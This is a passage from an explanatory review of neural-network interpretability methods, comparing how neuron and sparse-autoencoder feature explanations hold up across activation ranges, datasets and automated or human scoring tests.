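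The objection fails for the middle ranges, because only 1% of neurons had a default label in range 3 and none did in range 4. La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the labels change from range to range only because the masks differ in size, with larger masks favouring larger concepts. When they widened the range of activations step by step, colour labels became more common and object labels less common, although colours and objects take up similar areas on average. Ranges of equal size at the top and bottom of the scale also produced different kinds of label.

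"Low" in these results means close to zero. In ResNet-18, the lowest activations are also the closest to zero, because its neurons output zero in place of negative values. In a layer of DenseNet-161 that can output negative numbers, the activations near zero fall in the middle range, range 3, where 95% of neurons had a default label, compared with 5% in range 1 and 5% in range 5. The most negative activations in that layer, which a list of top activations can't include, thus have specific labels about as often as the most positive ones.

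### What changes between the middle and the top

In networks like ResNet-18, a neuron's labels often become more specific as activation rises, going from general concepts such as building or sky to particular objects. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialization. Neuron 455, whose labels describe increasingly specific streets, is one example. Within single images, too, the lower activations tend to lie around the object where activation is highest.

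Some of that halo may come from interpolation. The activation map in a late layer is much coarser than the image, so researchers interpolate to enlarge it, which fills the space between a peak and its surroundings with intermediate values. A formula for a middle range could then describe whatever usually surrounds the object, even if the neuron doesn't respond to those surroundings.

This can't happen when each image has only one activation. Oikarinen and Weng average each map into a single number. For each of their eight activation bands, they chart the share of images that belongs to each class or broader category in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Neuron 140 of ResNet-50 responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds in different bands. As with neuron 455, a more general label is enough, in this case "birds".

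Neuron 136 is harder to interpret. It responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng think these are two distinct roles, and the methods they compared against described only the snow. Their reading is plausible, but the chart alone doesn't establish it. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a husky standing in snow counts as a dog. If many of the dogs were in snow, "snow" would describe much more of the neuron's activity than it appears to from the chart. Testing the neuron on photographs of dogs indoors would settle this, because a neuron with a separate role for dogs should be active on those too.

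The upper end of the chart also needs careful reading because the highest bands hold the fewest images, so a few photographs can be enough for one class to dominate a band.

### How many neurons have unrelated triggers

La Rosa and colleagues repeated the manual inspection on 128 neurons, using the labels from all five ranges. They counted a neuron as having a single meaning only if all its labels were related. About 85% of the neurons failed this test, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found from top activations.

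The 31% and 85% figures aren't directly comparable. Mu and Andreas judged one formula of up to ten concepts per neuron, while La Rosa and colleagues judged five formulas of up to three, and more ranges mean more chances to find a mismatch. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, the share of neurons with a mismatch in at least one range would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. This is only an illustration, because real ranges aren't independent and a neuron can also fail because its labels differ between ranges. But it means the jump from 31% to 85% is no evidence that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

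It is also unclear how the judges treated default labels. If they had always counted a label like "black or blue or grey" as unrelated to, say, "windmill", at most about 7% of neurons could have been judged to have a single meaning, because the other 93% have a default label in the lowest range. About 15% were judged to have one, so the judges must have ignored at least some default labels. La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective and the numbers as only an indication. It is safer to treat a single coherent label in the highest range as weak evidence of a single meaning in lower ranges.

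### The same question in language models

Mu and Andreas studied a language network that compares pairs of sentences. For its neurons, they dropped the 0.5% threshold and counted every activation above zero. Scores kept rising as formulas grew past thirty concepts, whereas for image neurons they levelled off after about ten. The lower threshold may be part of the reason, but the concepts were also different. They were mostly common words and parts of speech, which are poorly suited to describing the meaning of a sentence.

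Two studies from the AI company Anthropic examined how sparse autoencoder features respond at different activation levels. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. Its strong activations were almost all on Arabic text, and the exceptions were concentrated among its weak activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) sampled text at different activation levels for several features and had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well each text matched the feature's description. The texts matched closely at high activation and less closely as activation fell. For instance, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

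The second study calls this specificity. It is closer to what this account calls coverage, measured level by level, because it tests whether the description fits cases that activate the neuron. It falls as activation weakens, whereas coverage in the ResNet-18 table rises. The results don't conflict, because the language study uses the same description at all levels, while the image study picks a new best label for each range, even "black or blue or grey" if nothing else overlaps more. The fixed description is the better test for an analyst who has written one explanation and wants to know where it stops working.

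The other San Francisco landmarks that weakly activate the feature are clearly related to the bridge, so this activation doesn't look like noise. It resembles neuron 140's response to birds more than it resembles neuron 136's behavior. The researchers suggested that activation strength may reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggested that the autoencoder may have learned the feature imperfectly. If either of the first two explanations is right, "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a good name for the feature but only partly explains when it is active.

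### Activations that no available label explains

The image results so far depend on a fixed list of labelled concepts, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to nothing in particular or to something missing from the list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) partly removed this limit in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. They replaced the hand-drawn masks, which mark where each concept appears in an image, with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any concept a user can type. They then searched over the five ranges as before.

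They first compared human masks with model-generated ones on 512 ResNet-18 neurons, using the same concepts for both. Average coverage fell from 0.35 in the lowest activation range to 0.18 in the highest with human masks, and from 0.33 to 0.21 with the model's masks, so replacing human annotators with the model made little difference to coverage.

The figure for the lowest range with human masks was higher in the 2023 study, at 0.54, with the same kind of network and the same source of images. The 2025 list had only 150 concepts and no colours, so when nothing matched, the search could not fall back on a colour and usually chose "building" with human masks and "person" with the model's. The shorter list probably caused most of the drop. If so, coverage in the lowest range depends largely on which very common concepts are on the list.

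The labels were less stable at high activation. The two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts, from the lowest activation range to the highest. Agreement is easy to reach in the low ranges because the same default labels recur from neuron to neuron. In the highest range, where labels are most specific, nearly half of the concepts depended on the source of the masks.

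Some of these disagreements were trivial. One neuron was a "CD player" detector according to the human masks and a "video player" detector according to the model's, and both labels probably refer to the same box. In other cases the segmentation model was wrong, as when it mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of the concepts to one source using finer categories than the other. For another 36%, both sources did poorly because the list had no good concept for what the neuron responded to, often a visual pattern. Replacing the human annotators doesn't solve that problem, since today's segmentation models are built to find objects and do poorly on abstract patterns.

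An open vocabulary lets an analyst add concepts that seem to be missing. La Rosa and Gilpin collect the images on which a neuron is active in the chosen range but part of its formula doesn't hold, then look at the active regions. For one neuron, whose formula consisted of trade names and brand names, these images led them to suspect that shops and shop windows were missing from the concept list. They added the missing concepts, regenerated the masks and ran the search again. The new formula included the added concepts and scored higher than the old one, which had scored 0.093. A wrong guess does little harm, because the search adopts a concept only if it overlaps better with the neuron's activations.

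The choice of concepts can also make an explanation broad and uninformative, even at high activation. For a network trained to tell bird species apart, a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday objects mostly produced the label "bird". In the highest activation range, its labels had an average coverage of 0.67 but a precision of only 0.03. A concept set with bird species, colours and body parts reduced coverage to 0.19 and raised precision to 0.13. People rated the two sets of labels almost equally on whether they had the right level of detail, giving the "bird" labels 3.2 out of 5 and the specific ones 3.3, but they found the specific ones far more relevant to the task.

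Searching for unexplained images can reveal a missing concept, but it doesn't measure how much remains unexplained, because the search preferentially selects images with large active regions instead of sampling at random. Coverage is a better measure of this. In ResNet-18's highest activation range, the formulas built from the model's masks still miss 79% of the active pixels on average.

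## How the choice of data changes the explanation

Looking at every activation range can reveal inputs that an explanation leaves out, but only if the dataset contains them. An analyst who repeats the same steps on the same neuron with a different dataset can reach an unrelated explanation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for BERT, an older language model from Google.

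### One neuron, three explanations

BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each of which Bolukbasi and colleagues call a neuron. The numbers mostly lie between −1 and 1, so no natural threshold separates activating cases from the rest. For each neuron, the researchers took the ten sentences with the highest values.

Suppose one analyst studies neuron 221 with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. Three of the sentences that activate it most are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. "Questions about the meaning of a song" is a reasonable explanation.

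A second analyst uses 58,645 passages from Wikipedia and finds that the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly open with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. This analyst describes the neuron as responding to "historical events introduced by a date". A third analyst using a sample of novels would find characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

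All three analysts followed the usual method correctly. The nine sentences the paper prints all contain proper names, but many other sentences do too, so "sentences with names" is probably far too broad. A better check is to test each explanation on the other datasets. If the second analyst is right, then in novels, sentences that open with a date should activate the neuron more than other sentences do.

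### How often a pattern appears, and how rarely it lasts

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was on four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a larger random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared. A set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top or random.

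| Ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, since random sentences show them much less often. But patterns were as common in the top sentences for random directions as in those for neurons, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the neuron itself represents a concept.

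Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The study doesn't report how many neurons kept the same pattern in all four, but its word counts give some idea. The researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated each neuron, then checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. A given token would do so by chance 1.7% of the time.

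| Datasets in which the trend appears | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| A given one | 23–30% |
| A given two | 7–11% |
| A given three | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

A trend found in one dataset therefore had only about a 7% chance of appearing in all the others. Still, 1.9% is higher than the 0.5% or so expected by chance, which is the product of the four datasets' rates. Some neurons do carry information that holds across datasets, but the tokens with the most trends include the quotation mark, "can" and "is", which are not very informative as explanations.

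### Why the pattern changes

One cause is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, where a sentence's 768 numbers are its coordinates. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from these coordinates with high accuracy. The top sentences in two datasets therefore come from different regions, much as the northernmost towns of Norway are fishing ports and those of Italy are Alpine villages. What the top sentences in one dataset have in common may reflect their region rather than what the neuron represents, just as fishing and mountains don't define "north".

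This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to share a topic. They distinguish three kinds of learned concept:

- A **global concept** becomes more common along some direction, wherever in the space one starts.
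- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

An analyst who reads top sentences can easily mistake a local concept for a global one. To test this, the researchers measured whether top sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours. The match was better where annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than where they had not (0.010). This supports the idea, though both values are small and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four datasets.

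Unusual sentences also recur among different neurons' top tens. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. These sentences only partly explain why the patterns changed between datasets, because the patterns still changed when the researchers removed the farthest 1% or 10%. Annotators also contributed some error, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

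Differences in activation level may explain part of the result. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences from two datasets, the activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so the pattern in the weaker set may belong to a lower activation range.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity. The distinction matters because a list can fully describe a neuron with a few unrelated triggers, but if the patterns depend on which part of activation space a dataset occupies, each new dataset can add another pattern.

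### Newer models and sparse autoencoder features

Evidence on whether the result carries over is mostly indirect. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the problem because each one promotes a particular next word and their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper does not test this claim, and two parts of one collection are not many. It also concedes that the problem could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

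The closest parallel comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who explained the same sparse autoencoder features separately on the Pile, cleaned web text, Wikipedia and computer code. For feature 4081 of the language model Apertus-8B, the explanations were titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions with "by", and assembly language (a low-level programming language). This feature looks a lot like neuron 221. The explanations for feature 7223 of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, are easier to reconcile. They mention bacteria and diseases on the first three corpora and computer viruses on code, so "infections, biological or digital" would cover them all.

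The paper includes these features as illustrations, so they don't show how common either case is. But on code, three of the four features, from two different models, received explanations about assembly language. Those explanations may describe the code sample more than the features.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. As with random directions in BERT, a feature can be easy to explain without being a concept the model has learned.

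Whether features keep their meaning on new data depends on the task. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked in the language model Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that these features transferred inconsistently to other datasets. Results were better for image models in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), where autoencoder features classified unfamiliar kinds of images more accurately than the original representations did, except in a ResNet. That test used many features together, though, and a classifier can succeed even if the explanation of any single feature is partial. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that features may detect an unseen concept accurately but cover only part of it.

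The data used to train a sparse autoencoder also affect which features exist to be explained. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, describes an autoencoder trained on the Pile that had no good set of features for the direction linked to refusing requests. One trained on chat data did better. An analyst could explain every feature in the first autoencoder perfectly and still miss how the model represents refusal.

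### How much scores depend on the corpus and the draw

An explanation can score well even when a different corpus would have produced a different explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each explanation on the same corpus that supplied its examples. One of their scores, simulation, is the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. For feature 63699 of Apertus-8B, the four explanations ranged from headings to assembly language, yet all had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82.

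The choice of corpus also determines which features get a score. Of the 264 Apertus features that were active on at least one corpus, 20 had no activating examples in the sample from the Pile, even though the autoencoder was trained on that collection.

To measure how stable the scores were, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. To vary the examples, they made five random draws of ten texts from a feature's top 100. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, while a value near 0 means one score barely helps predict the next. Detection, the other score shown, measures how well a language model can use the explanation to tell activating texts from random ones.

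| What changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

New draws from a single corpus agree about as poorly as draws from different corpora, and for Apertus they agree even less, so the first row does not show the effect of the corpus alone. The study is strong evidence that a single score is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that features behave differently on different corpora.

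The explanations themselves do not cause the instability between draws. Feature 2208 of Pythia-160M received nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations, in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Something else in the procedure may explain the differences between draws. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. These averages cover about 239 features, so random variation in individual features should move them by only about 0.02. The five averages for Apertus-8B were similar to those for Pythia-160M and ranked the draws in the same order, which suggests that something common to all features in a draw, such as the make-up of the test texts, shifted the scores. A uniform shift would leave the ranking of features intact, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than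 chance would predict, so such a shift can't be the full explanation.

### Testing on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, and Oikarinen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the BERT study. Ranking each dataset separately is safer than pooling them, because if the ten top sentences in one dataset all activate the neuron more than any sentence in the other, the pooled top ten contains nothing from the second dataset.

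Coverage depends on the collection of inputs used to measure it. In the invented example, "skiing" described 400 of the neuron's 1,000 activating images, a coverage of 0.40. Suppose the dataset had ten times as many skiing images, and the neuron was still active on 80% of them. The neuron would then have 4,600 activating images, 4,000 of them showing skiing. Coverage would rise to 0.87 and precision would stay at 0.80. The neuron and the explanation would be the same, but the mix of images would be different. Averaging over several datasets doesn't remove this dependence, because the average depends on how much weight each dataset gets.

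An explanation that holds on several datasets may still fail on another. In BERT, about half of the token trends that held in three datasets failed in the fourth.

Some gaps in an explanation can remain however many similar datasets are used. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a neuron that may recognise planes, or only planes in the sky. As with dogs and snow for neuron 136, pictures showing one without the other would settle the question, but an analyst will look for such pictures only after suspecting that the sky matters.

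## Tests that use an explanation to predict a neuron's activity

An analyst can test an explanation by using it to predict a neuron's activations on inputs that were not used to write it. If the explanation "skiing" gives correct predictions for inputs about snow but wrong ones for inputs about dogs, it is partial. Either a language model or people can make the predictions, and in both cases the result depends heavily on which inputs the analyst tests.

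### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI published the best-known automatic test in May 2023. It has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, laid out as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and writes a short explanation.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 reads the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token.
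3. Score: the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI explained about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,700 of the explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that OpenAI read such a score as a sign that, in GPT-4's judgment, the explanation captures most of what the neuron does on its strongest inputs. This is a narrower claim than saying that the explanation describes everything that activates the neuron.

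### Top-and-random excerpts or random excerpts alone

Those scores come from five top excerpts and five random ones per neuron. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) say this kind of mixture became standard because it takes little compute. Simulating hundreds of excerpts per feature would take far more. The mixture biases the score towards top activations but also makes it less noisy.

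Using only random excerpts avoids the bias, but few of them activate the neuron. The invented neuron from earlier, which is active on 1% of images, would be inactive on all five images in a random sample about 95% of the time. The real activations would then all be zero, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of values never varies.

The same neuron shows how large the bias can be. Its explanation, "skiing", leaves out 60% of the activating images. The table gives the correlation that a very large test would produce, assuming the top images all show skiing and every activating image has its group's mean activation.

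| Test images | Correlation (active or inactive) | Correlation (raw activations) |
|---|---|---|
| Random images only | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Half top images, half random images | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

The 600 images that "skiing" misses make up only 0.3% of the mixed test. Almost all the variation in activation is between the top images, which show skiing, and the inactive ones, which don't, so "skiing" predicts it well. A top-and-random score therefore mostly measures whether an explanation separates a neuron's strongest inputs from ordinary ones. A random-only score is better evidence about the other inputs that activate the neuron if the sample is large, but a correlation with raw activations still gives more weight to the strongest inputs.

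### An audit of the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked whether explanations with high simulation scores are accurate. The researchers selected 300 of the 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each.

To measure precision, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated on it. To measure coverage, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token, so they used a simple program for explanations about spelling. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

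Average precision was 0.64, so a typical neuron was inactive on about seven of the 20 phrases that fit its explanation. Average coverage was 0.50, so half of what activated a typical neuron didn't fit its explanation. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the original explanations carry information. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday". It also activated on part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

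The audit counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. This makes the coverage test strict, because it includes weak activations that OpenAI didn't claim to explain. The threshold is as lenient as possible for precision, since raising it could only reduce the number of phrases that count as activating the neuron. The precision of 0.64 is therefore stronger evidence against the explanations than the coverage result.

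The correlation between an explanation's F1 and its original simulation score was −0.1, so among these 300 explanations, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. But all of their simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is weak evidence about the full range. An explanation that scores 0.9 may well be better than one that scores 0.1.

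Several neurons may also respond to the same concept, so the researchers tested groups of neurons with similar explanations. They trained a simple weighted sum of each group's activations to predict whether a phrase fits the explanation. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. However, 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added only 0.04.

### A wrong explanation with a perfect score

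The paper's explanation "2000 and 2001", for a neuron that activates only on "2000", can get a perfect simulation score. The simulator correctly predicts an activation on "2000" in each of the five top excerpts. If no random excerpt contains either year, it also correctly predicts zero everywhere else, so the correlation is 1.

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", it would take about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including one.

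Even if one of the five random excerpts contained "2001" and so revealed the error, the score would not fall much. The simulator would predict six activations of equal strength, five of them real, and the correlation would be about 0.91, still well above 0.8. The audit's own method finds the error easily, because about half of the phrases GPT-3.5 lists for this explanation should involve "2001".

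### Detection and fuzzing

Later tests use simpler predictions, so the same budget covers more examples. In 2024, the research organisation EleutherAI estimated that simulation needs about 24,000 prompt tokens to score five examples, while EleutherAI's two alternatives need fewer than 800. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with a small commercial model would have cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either alternative.

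In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a few texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI ranked the activating texts from weakest to strongest activation and drew five from each tenth, plus 20 random texts that don't activate the feature. In fuzzing, every text contains marked tokens, and the model judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI used seven texts from each tenth, five with correct marks and two with marks on random tokens.

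Both tests treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information for sparse autoencoder features, because a feature is inactive on most inputs, so most of the variation in its activation is between active and inactive.

EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts that the model accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.50. For the invented neuron, a perfect scorer using the explanation "skiing" would accept 40% of the activating images and reject 99.9% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The same explanation scored 0.99 on the mixed simulation test.

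Explanations of GPT-2 features predicted weak activations less well than strong ones. Writing the explanations from examples across the whole range of activations, not just the top, reduced this gap. EleutherAI notes that this is expected when the examples used for writing and testing come from the same distribution. An analyst who cares about coverage therefore has reason to sample the whole range for both writing and testing.

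Scores from the new tests had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. The two approaches broadly agree, but the explanations that score best on one would often differ from those that score best on the other.

Detection is better at finding missing cases than overly broad explanations. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "don't", the activating texts with "won't" will reveal the missing case. If the explanation is just "the word stop", revealing the error requires texts in which "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't" before it, and 20 random texts will rarely include one.

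In these experiments, the language model almost always failed to recognise wrongly marked texts in the fuzzing test, so the fuzzing scores are weak evidence that an explanation identifies the right tokens. EleutherAI suspects that the task was too hard for the model.

### Recall at each level of activation

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a detection test that shows where explanations miss cases. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. They then compared descriptions based on this text with descriptions based on the 16 passages in a corpus that most strongly activate the feature.

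The test covered 512 sparse autoencoder features from Qwen3.6-27B, a current open-weight language model. Each feature was tested on 20 passages that activated it, five from each of four equal-width bands between zero and its maximum activation, and on 20 other passages, ten of which came close to activating it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the descriptions and judged which passages fit them.

| Source of the description | Balanced accuracy | Activating passages accepted (recall) | Other passages rejected |
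|---|---|---|---|
| Top corpus passages | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Generated texts with the highest activation | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Generated texts with the most varied wording | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Top corpus passages for a different feature | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The corpus descriptions had a recall of 0.71 overall but only 0.37 in the lowest band. If each band supplied a quarter of the passages, recall in the other three averaged about 0.82. This is approximate because the researchers added more top passages when a band had too few.

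The overall recall of 0.71 probably overstates coverage, because bands of equal width give strong activations as much weight as weak ones, which are usually far more common. If 80% of a feature's activating passages were in the lowest band, coverage would be about 0.46 by these figures. EleutherAI's tenths avoid this problem because they contain equal numbers of activating texts.

Suppose the invented neuron's activations run from 0 to 8, with every skiing image above 2 and every other image below 2. If that range were divided into four equal bands, skiing images would fill the top three, and "skiing" would have a recall of 0.75, compared with a coverage of 0.40.

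For about 30% of features, the best of eight generated texts was expected to activate the feature more strongly than any passage in 10 million tokens of the corpus. But the descriptions written from the generated texts were narrower. Their recall was lower in every band, by 0.27 in the lowest (to about 0.10), 0.37 and 0.34 in the middle two, and 0.29 in the highest.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the generated texts for a feature all illustrate the same aspect of it. Choosing 16 varied texts out of 64 barely helped, which fits that idea but doesn't prove it. The corpus descriptions had two other advantages. The test passages came from the same kind of text as the corpus, and Claude saw almost twice as much text when writing those descriptions.

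A description that rejects most of the test's inactive passages can still have low precision on ordinary text, because half of the test's passages activate the feature and far fewer ordinary passages do. Suppose that a description accepts 71% of activating passages and 9% of the rest, and that the feature is active in one passage per hundred. Out of 10,000 passages, the description would correctly accept 71 and wrongly accept 891, a precision of 7%. It would probably wrongly accept less than 9% of inactive passages in ordinary text, since half of the test's inactive passages were near misses. But for a feature this rare, even a 1% rate would give a precision of only about 42%.

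### When the feature itself has no clear pattern

A failed prediction may mean that the explanation is poor, or that the feature has no pattern that a short explanation could describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to tell these cases apart. The study covered all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, the experts could see 20 activating texts from four levels of activation, explanations by three language models, and scores for detection, fuzzing and textual similarity. They counted a feature as well explained only if the explanations matched the pattern across all its activating texts and separated those texts from others. Otherwise, they checked whether the explanations had missed a pattern in the wording or context, or whether the feature was noisy, meaning that its activating texts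 had no coherent pattern. They also checked separately for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily.

Each expert gave a final label to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on the expert's judgments labelled the rest.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explanation missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
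| Concept divided arbitrarily | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

By this count, 84% to 89% of the failures came from noisy features, and better explanations would fix only a small share of the failures. But some of the features counted as noisy may have several unrelated triggers, which a list could describe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such polysemantic features may need their own category.

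The percentages are also rough. One of the researchers labelled a reference set of 233 features with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' manual labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The software's default setting for screening out low-scoring explanations also aimed for a roughly even split between adequate and inadequate ones, which may have influenced the near-even result. The finding that noisy features are the main problem is more reliable, because all three experts reached it separately.

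Rules that used only automatic scores and other measurements identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them well explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of them in their sessions. A feature can therefore have a good detection score even when an expert sees no common pattern in the texts that activate it.

### People predicting activations from images

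In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people's predictions without giving them a written explanation. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

The study covered 767 neurons from nine image networks, with 30 people judging each neuron. In the easiest version, the two new images also came from the extremes of the neuron's activation range. People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were synthetic images made to activate the neuron. People did no better with neurons from any other network than with those from GoogLeNet, the oldest one, so larger networks and more training data had not made individual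 neurons easier to understand.

For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers then kept the same examples but sampled the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of using the strongest. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower percentiles. With synthetic examples, it fell close to chance on the harder task. The neurons that people understood best at the strongest activations were not reliably the ones they understood best at weaker activations.

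This is direct evidence that top images give people a partial understanding of a neuron, but it doesn't show what they are missing. The neuron may respond to something else at lower activations, as neuron 136 does to dogs. Or the two new images may differ less in activation, which would make the choice harder even for someone who understands the neuron well.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because the images might come from separate modes of activity. They found that activations formed a single peak with a smooth tail, and concluded that the neuron probably behaved similarly throughout. That inference is weak because the shape of the distribution shows only how often each level of activation occurs, not what the images contain. Activations for images of skiing and images of dogs could easily overlap enough to form a single smooth curve.

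### Ranking methods over all images

Oikarinen and colleagues instead showed crowdsourced raters an explanation and 15 images, and asked them to select the images that fit it. The researchers then used the importance sampling described earlier to estimate the correlation between these judgments and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset.

They compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B-16, another kind of image network. Each method gave a neuron a single description:

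- Linear Explanations, which can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, could use only one concept here.
- CLIP-Dissect matches activations to concepts with an image-and-text model.
- INVERT chooses the class label that the neuron's activation best separates from the other images.
- Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, and MAIA can also edit images or generate new ones to test its ideas.

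Two raters judged 90 images for each neuron and description, and the whole study cost $720. The researchers combined the ratings once on their own and once with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present.

| Method | ResNet-50, raters only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, raters only | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
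| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first in all four comparisons. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, whereas the language models focused on the images that activated a neuron most and produced descriptions that were too specific. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying only the range of activations.

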